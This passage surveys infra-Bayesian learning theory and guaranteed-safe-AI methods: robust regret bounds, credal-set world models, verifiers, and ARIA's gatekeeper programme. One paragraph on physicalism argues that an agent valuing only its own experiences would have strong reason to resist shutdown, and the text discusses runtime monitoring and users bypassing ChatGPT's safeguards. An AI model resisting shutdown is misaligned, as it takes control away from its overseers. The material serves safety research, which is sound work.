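Suppose the true hypothesis allows the first arm to win between 30% and 70% of the time and the second between 40% and 80%. With a win worth 1, V* is 0.4 and the benchmark for 1,000 rounds is 400. If the second arm in fact wins 60% of the time, a learner that always plays it earns 600 and has regret of −200.

Most work on adversarial learning uses a more demanding benchmark, the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, avoid it because regret against it must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust problems. They also show that their own benchmark is stronger than it first appears, because several hypotheses can be true at once and a learner with low regret on all of them must match the highest value that any true one guarantees. If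 the class also contains the true hypothesis "the second arm wins 60% of the time", the learner has to average about 0.6.

Their learner keeps an estimate of how the world responds to each action. It chooses actions so that its regret would be low under every hypothesis that fits the estimate, or so that the outcomes will soon show which hypotheses are wrong. A credal set fits if the estimated distribution of outcomes lies in or close to it. The estimate doesn't have to match the whole set, because the adversary may be using only part of what the hypothesis allows.

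Appel and Kosoy proved that a learner can keep its regret against the guaranteed value from growing faster than √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors, both in robust bandits with linear structure and in reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, total regret after a million rounds would be about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. The previous bound for reinforcement learning grew as T^(2/3), which gives 10,000 after a million rounds. They did not address how long their learner would take to compute its choices.

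Kosoy and Pathak's October 2026 paper gives a learner that runs in polynomial time, so its computing time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It covers a special case in which the possible arms and the possible outcomes each fill a ball and the reward is linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome.

The first version of the learner records what it has seen as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball containing combinations of arms and average outcomes. It plays, for a block of n rounds, the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid. If the block's average outcome falls outside, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. The learner is optimistic because the ellipsoid starts small and leaves out many bad outcomes. Each arm it plays either yields about as much reward as it expected or teaches it something new. Each enlargement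 increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only a few blocks go badly. Over T rounds, the total regret is about n + T/√n, which is smallest when n is around T^(2/3).

Kosoy and Pathak proved that T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, then gave their notes to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound to √T. The improved learner replaces the ellipsoid's sharp edge with a gradual penalty and ends a block as soon as the average outcome strays too far. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can do better, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require regret of order √T.

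Small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This happens if the outcomes fill a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) instead of a ball, if the arms fill a general shape with flat sides, or if the equations become slightly more complex. In all these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. The simplex result is discouraging because the probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

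### A first working agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first agent that stores infradistributions and updates them in this way. The agent keeps only the corner points of each set, since these alone determine the worst case. With a single a-measure, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

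One test used the two arms from the example above, with winning chances of 30–70% and 40–80%. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second arm, which guarantees a winning chance of at least 40%. Bayesian agents that were certain of one pair of chances sometimes chose the first arm, where the chance could be as low as 30%. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who treated all the permitted chances as equally likely would also have picked the second arm.

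In the more informative test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents didn't know which was which. In risky worlds the better arm was also a trap, with a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave risky worlds a probability that was either correct or badly wrong. Two of them were "greedy", meaning they always played the arm with the highest expected reward. The regret figures below compare each agent with the best policy for someone who knows the true world, which is a different benchmark from Kosoy's.

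| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior in dangerous worlds and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its beliefs, hardly reduced the damage from the wrong prior.

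This caution reduced the agent's reward in safe worlds. The regret figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe at each pull of the trapped arm. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices. The agent found out which arm was better and then avoided it. Its regret against Kosoy's benchmark would be close to zero, because neither arm can guarantee more than 0.3 if the world might be risky.

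The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was. With the same 1% chance of catastrophe, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10α to a Bayesian who assigns probability α to risky worlds. A greedy Bayesian who knew which arm was better would therefore avoid it whenever α exceeded 4%. Knightian uncertainty protected the agent from a serious mistake in the prior, but in this test a mildly pessimistic prior would have protected it too.

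These problems were tiny, with a few possible outcomes and no changing state for the agent to track. The agent's regret against the best policy for the true world still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the agent's performance need not approach that policy's, however long it runs.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a visible $1 behind. The agent, which knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, correctly left the $1 whenever that accuracy was above 55%.

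Diffractor and Vanessa describe a way to express such problems as a choice among ordinary environments. In one environment the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and in the other it expects the agent to take both. If the agent does something the predictor didn't expect, the agent receives an imaginary reward higher than any real one. The worst case is then always the environment where the prediction was right, which is worth $10 to an agent that takes only the closed box and $1 to one that takes both. Without the imaginary reward, the worst case would always be an empty box, and the agent would take both.

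### An agent that has to find itself in the world

So far the agent has been separate from its environment, sending it actions and receiving observations. But a real AI system runs on a computer that is part of its environment. Physics doesn't single out any observer, so an agent that wants to predict its own observations from a physical theory needs extra "bridge rules". These specify where the agent is and how, for example, the state of the atoms around it determines the pixels its camera records.

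Bridge rules make a simple world look complicated and distort which hypotheses seem simple. For example, the hypothesis that the laws of physics change when every pixel goes black is short to state in terms of pixels. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses about its observations would therefore take seriously the possibility that putting a towel over its camera would change the laws of physics.

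Kosoy and Appel published an alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, in 2021, and Kosoy discussed it in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022). A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the physical state of the world and the outputs of computer programs. The agent is uncertain about the outputs because it can't run every program. The main construction, the bridge transform, is used to infer from this joint belief which programs the physical world is running. If the world would look different had a program given a different output, it must contain information about that output and so be running the program.

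Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and a physical switch is up with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.2 if it is 1. The two distributions differ by 0.7, so the upper probability that the world is not running the program is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the output made no difference to the switch, that upper probability would be 1.

An agent can apply the same test to its own program. It locates itself by determining on which inputs the world is running that program, and those inputs are its real experiences. The construction needs Knightian uncertainty about what programs output. With precise probabilities, it fails, implying that the world is running more or less every program.

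Physicalism matters to Kosoy's agenda because an AI meant to help people needs to identify them as agents in the physical world and work out what they want. The theory includes a measure of how intelligently a program pursues a given goal, based on how rarely a random policy would do at least as well. If one random policy in 1,024 would, the program scores 10 bits. Kosoy later based an alignment proposal, PreDCA, on physicalism. When Kosoy and Appel published the theory, they had proved its basic mathematical properties but no regret bounds for agents that use it.

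The theory also restricts what an agent can value. The bridge transform can show that the world is running a program but never that it is not, because a more detailed look at the world might always reveal further computations. A physicalist agent therefore can't count it as a loss when the world runs more programs and nothing else changes, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For such an agent, the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering can never make things worse. If the agent cares only about its own experiences, its worst outcome is its own death, which would give it a strong reason to resist being shut down.

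The principle fits human values badly because people can easily imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy has called this the strongest objection to the theory. Kosoy and Appel suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, or that an agent may rank other outcomes below death because it can never be certain that death is the end. They also considered that the theory might be wrong, but the simplest fix makes an agent's conclusions inconsistent when it moves to a more detailed description of the world. LessWrong's index of posts on the subject, *Infra-Bayesianism*, includes a 2023 post in which David Matolcsi calls the principle a problem, and Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* from April 2025.

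## Proving a bound on harm with an imprecise world model

A regret bound limits how much a learner loses over a long run, but one of those losses could be a disaster. Where that matters, some researchers want a proof, before anyone uses the system, that the chance of harm stays below an agreed limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls methods that aim for such proofs "guaranteed safe AI".

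They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. ChatGPT went through months of detailed testing, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A million safe miles in a driverless car are weak evidence that the next million will be safe if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars.

### World model, specification and verifier

The method has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation about how much risk to take. A verifier then uses the world model to check the system against the specification, and produces a proof or a numerical bound that others can check. It can do this even if the AI system is a black box.

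In the formal definition, S is the set of world states, A the set of actions and O the set of observations. Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of subsets of X.

policy π: past observations and actions → Δ(A)

world model m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

specification ψ: (π, m) → a number in [0, 1]

verifier V: (π, m) → P([0, 1])

The world model takes a state and an action and returns either a single distribution or a credal set of distributions over the next observation and state. The specification assigns a number to each pairing of policy and world model, such as the highest probability of a collision under any distribution the model allows. The verifier computes that number or a range that contains it. The system is guaranteed safe if the number, or the whole range, falls within limits set beforehand, for example below one in a million.

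### People as a set of possible behaviours

The world model for a household robot or a driverless car must include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that auditors could understand a highly accurate model of human behaviour, and point out that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose listing what people might do without saying how likely each action is. The verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour on the list.

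For example, a model could assume that a pedestrian can move in any direction at up to three metres per second. A car that leaves room for all those movements is safe without predicting where the pedestrian will go. But if the set of possible behaviours also includes hiding behind a parked car and leaping out at the last moment, no car can safely drive down the street. Designers can reduce this problem by using such sets only for people and more exact models for brakes and sensors.

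### A hundred steps

Suppose that a system takes 100 steps, that failures at different steps are independent, and that the world model puts the chance of failure at each step between 0.001 and 0.003. If the chance is p at every step,

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

This is about 9.5% when p is 0.001 and 26% when p is 0.003. If the specification allows at most 20%, the verifier issues no certificate because the worst case exceeds that limit, even though the midpoint of 0.002 gives only 18.1%. Letting the rate vary from step to step doesn't change the bound, since the worst case is then a rate of 0.003 at every step.

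To get a certificate, the developers need either evidence that p is below about 0.0022 or a shorter run. A run of 74 steps passes, with a worst case of 19.9%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest time limits like this, after which the system would shut down or enter a safe mode unless it passed verification again. Renewing the certificate without new evidence would defeat the purpose of the limit, because two runs of 74 steps have a combined worst case of 36%.

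### Working backwards from the end

In most tasks the risk depends on where the system is and what it does. A robust Markov decision process describes such a task step by step, with a credal set C(s, a) for what follows each action a in each state s. Let W_t(s) be the highest probability of reaching a goal that the system can guarantee from state s with t steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. Before that,

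W_t(s) = max over a of min { Σ p(s′)·W_{t−1}(s′) : p in C(s, a) }

The calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. At each state, it finds the worst distribution for each action, then picks the action with the best worst case. To check an existing policy, the verifier uses the policy's action instead of choosing the best one.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives an example in which a robot has two moves to get from the first of three points to the third. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. From the middle point with one move left, its chance of reaching the third point is at least 0.6. From the start with two moves left, the chance is at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

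This recursion finds the worst case for each state and action separately, so it is exact only if the unknown probabilities can vary independently. Suppose a steady wind helps one move exactly as much as it hinders the other, so the two success probabilities always add up to 1.5. The true worst case is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, but the recursion uses 0.6 for both moves and returns 0.36. If the specification requires a 50% chance of success, the verifier refuses to certify the robot even though it meets the requirement.

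That error is at least on the safe side. People usually assume independence, a condition called rectangularity, because it lets them solve the states one at a time. They can't do that when the worst choice in one state restricts the choices in another, and if the links between states are arbitrary, even finding the worst case for a fixed policy is NP-hard.

### Naming the unknowns

Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, IMP, lets modellers record which unknowns are linked. Each unknown probability has a name, and choices vary independently unless they use the same name, in which case they share one unknown probability. If a programmer joins two pieces of a model that happen to use the same name, the compiler rejects the program to prevent accidental links.

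The difference can be large. Suppose a fair coin selects one of two gambles. The first pays 10 with an unknown probability and otherwise pays nothing. The second loses 10 with an unknown probability and otherwise loses nothing. If the two probabilities must be equal, the gains and losses cancel and the expected value is 0. If they can vary independently, the expected value can be anything from −5 to 5.

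IMP finds exact bounds by trying every combination of extreme values, which takes 4 runs for two unknowns, 16 for four and over a million for 20. No method is likely to avoid this growth in general, so Liell-Cock and Staton offer two shortcuts. One is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the calculation in one pass. Its bounds always contain the true ones but can be too wide, as in the coin example, where it gives −5 to 5 even when the two gambles share an unknown.

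The other shortcut, searching for the worst case by gradient descent, is an unsafe basis for a certificate. In one test, a robot has two moves to cross a road, scoring 10 for reaching the far side, −10 for stopping in the middle and 0 for staying put. Each move goes forwards with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. Liell-Cock and Staton report a worst expected score of 4.5. But if that probability is 0.5 for both moves and the robot never moves backwards, it reaches the far side with probability 0.25 and ends in the middle with probability 0.5, so its expected score is −2.5.

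### Where the sets come from

So far we have taken the credal sets as given. The simplest source is an expert who states the lowest and highest failure rates they consider credible. For systems with many parts, modellers can use a credal network, which is a Bayesian network with a credal set for each variable instead of a single table of probabilities. Both networks are diagrams of which variables directly influence which. A credal network suits experts who can judge each direct influence but not the whole system.

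A credal classifier learns from data to return, for a given image, a set of probability distributions over the possible labels. One way to build it is to train an ensemble of networks and take the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each label. Another is to run Bayesian learning from several priors. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, instead trains one network to assign weight to groups of labels as well as single labels, and derives a credal set from those weights.

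In October, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) objected to most of these methods in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. Classifiers built from ensembles or sets of priors measure how much models trained on the same data disagree, so the width of the set is "governed by the training procedure rather than the test instance". When Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells with increasing severity, prediction accuracy fell sharply, but the sets from existing methods hardly widened. A verifier using those sets would have treated the most corrupted images almost like clean ones.

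Their own method widens the set when few training examples resemble the case at hand. It drops poorly fitting distributions as the Alpha Cut rule does. For example, with a single failure rate p, the probability of k trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᵏ. This is highest, at 1, when p is zero, so a cut at 5% of that maximum leaves values of p from 0 to 1 − 0.05^(1/k). The upper limit is 26% after ten clean trials and 0.3% after a thousand, which is the limit used in the 100-step example. Certifying that the chance of any failure over all 100 steps is at most 20% would take about 1,340 clean trials.

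In a simulated driving task, a shortcut through a hazard caused a crash on about 27% of trips. As long as the data contained no crashes, a risk-averse agent with a single best estimate estimated the danger as zero and took the shortcut. The agent with credal sets never crashed, however little data it had. But the method depends on how well the network measures similarity, and Löhr and colleagues leave open whether its sets can have formal guarantees. A certificate needs such guarantees because its bound applies to the real world only if the set contains the truth.

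### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme to build tools for such proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned it around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI act only within limits it could verify. The programme had three parts: a modelling language with a proof checker, machine learning to build models and train controllers, and applications such as balancing electricity grids.

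The language was to combine Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in one mathematical structure. Dalrymple's reason was that some spaces of possibilities don't come with a probability distribution, or even an agreed meaning for "equally likely". Dalrymple also hoped that a working example would persuade rival developers to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped choosing a team for the machine-learning work, the second part of the plan. Frontier models had repeatedly exceeded expectations, and Dalrymple now expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities without ARIA's help.

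In May 2026, Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, published a new plan. *Safeguarded AI* version 2.0 confirms that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million into tools. Ammann also judges that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the plan focuses on making society more resilient. Ammann doesn't argue for that judgement in the plan. One possible reason is that faster AI progress leaves less time to develop the method, and in Dalrymple's original argument, cooperation depended on the method being ready soon enough.

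The first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for the internet links that power grids and water systems now rely on. An American military research programme had already shown that verified software could withstand sustained attacks, even on a crewed helicopter. The obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, which AI can now write much faster.

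The plan for the modelling language still includes support for both probabilistic and Knightian uncertainty, and Ammann lists imprecise probabilistic models among the systems that later applications should cover. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Staton's project on probability as active and Kosoy's on learning theory as closed. The early applications will probably do little to test whether the language can combine the two kinds of uncertainty. A proof that a program has no exploitable bug covers every input an attacker might send, which is a simple case of Knightian uncertainty that involves few probabilities.

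### A belief as a score for every distribution

A shared modelling language also needs a common account of what a belief is. In July 2026 Dalrymple proposed that a belief is a function that scores every possible probability distribution by how much it conflicts with what the believer thinks. A score of 0 means no conflict, and an infinite score means the belief rules the distribution out. The function must be lower semicontinuous, so the score can't jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of distributions. One combines beliefs by adding their scores.

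A credal set gives a score of 0 to each distribution in the set and infinity to every other distribution. In the infra-Bayesian case without constant offsets, the score is −log λ, where λ is the largest scale the belief attaches to the distribution. A scale of 1 gives a score of 0, and a scale of 1/4 gives about 1.39. The definition also covers beliefs that no convex set can express, such as the belief that two events are independent.

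Bayesian updating also becomes addition. The prior scores each distribution by its relative entropy, a standard measure of how far it departs from the prior. An observation adds zero to the score of every distribution that gives the observation probability 1, and infinity to the rest, which rules them out. The sum is lowest at the usual Bayesian posterior, where it equals −log of the observation's prior probability, so data with a prior probability of 1/8 leave a score of about 2.08. Ordinary updating discards this number, although it measures how badly the data fit the model as a whole.

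Oliver Richardson, who developed probabilistic dependency graphs with Joseph Halpern, questioned whether such freedom helps modellers. He argued that choosing a score for every distribution directly requires far more decisions, with less guidance. A probabilistic dependency graph records separate, possibly conflicting statements about how some variables depend on others, with a degree of confidence in each. Adding up the conflicts yields a score of the kind Dalrymple describes. The graph also preserves where a belief came from. Someone who states P(X) and P(Y given X) may reach the same joint distribution as someone who states P(Y) and P(X given Y), but the two will revise it differently if one of those statements proves faulty.

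Dalrymple agreed that the graphs are the best published notation, and presented the general definition as the meaning that different notations can translate into. Another reader added that anyone who prefers the graphs can still use them. Dalrymple also pointed to systems with a continuum of variables, such as random processes spread over space, which a graph with finitely many nodes doesn't capture directly. The two proposals are compatible, but Richardson's point about origins matters a lot for safety work, because an auditor who finds a bad assumption has to know which conclusions depend on it.

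### False guarantees and empty ones

A valid proof can still give a false guarantee if the true distribution lies outside the set. In the 100-step example, the certificate covers failure rates up to 0.003. If the real rate were 0.01, the chance of failure would be 63%. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't solve this problem. As Ammann notes, easier proofs concentrate trust in the specification and the assumptions around it.

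Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include uncertainty about the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps under the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 90.5%. But someone has to justify ε, which is open to the same doubt as the model. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible, but such an AI would not show that people can build or audit one.

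Their better reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and an explicit model exposes those assumptions to criticism. An explicit model also makes it possible to monitor whether observations still fit it. If they stop fitting, the monitor can hand control to a simpler backup system instead of shutting the controller down, which would be dangerous in a moving car, for example. The leftover score in Dalrymple's account of belief is one natural measure of the misfit. Monitoring only works if signs that the model is wrong appear before the disaster does.

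Widening the set makes a false guarantee less likely but can make it impossible to certify any useful system. If the failure rate per step could be anything up to 0.05, the worst-case probability of at least one failure over 100 steps is 99.4%, and only a system that does almost nothing would pass. Gamma-maximin is prone to being overcautious in the same way.

However, a wide set doesn't always produce a wide bound. Liell-Cock and Staton model the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car, and the host opens another door to reveal a goat. When the contestant has picked the car, the host can open either of the other doors, and nobody knows which one the host prefers. Whatever the preference, switching to the remaining door wins with probability exactly 2/3. Similarly, engineers can sometimes design a system so that the things they know least about hardly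 affect its safety.

A useful bound on harm is easiest to prove for narrow tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computer chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. For a general assistant, harm can depend on how any of its users act on its advice, so the world model has to allow a wide set of human behaviours in almost every situation, which makes a useful bound hard to prove.
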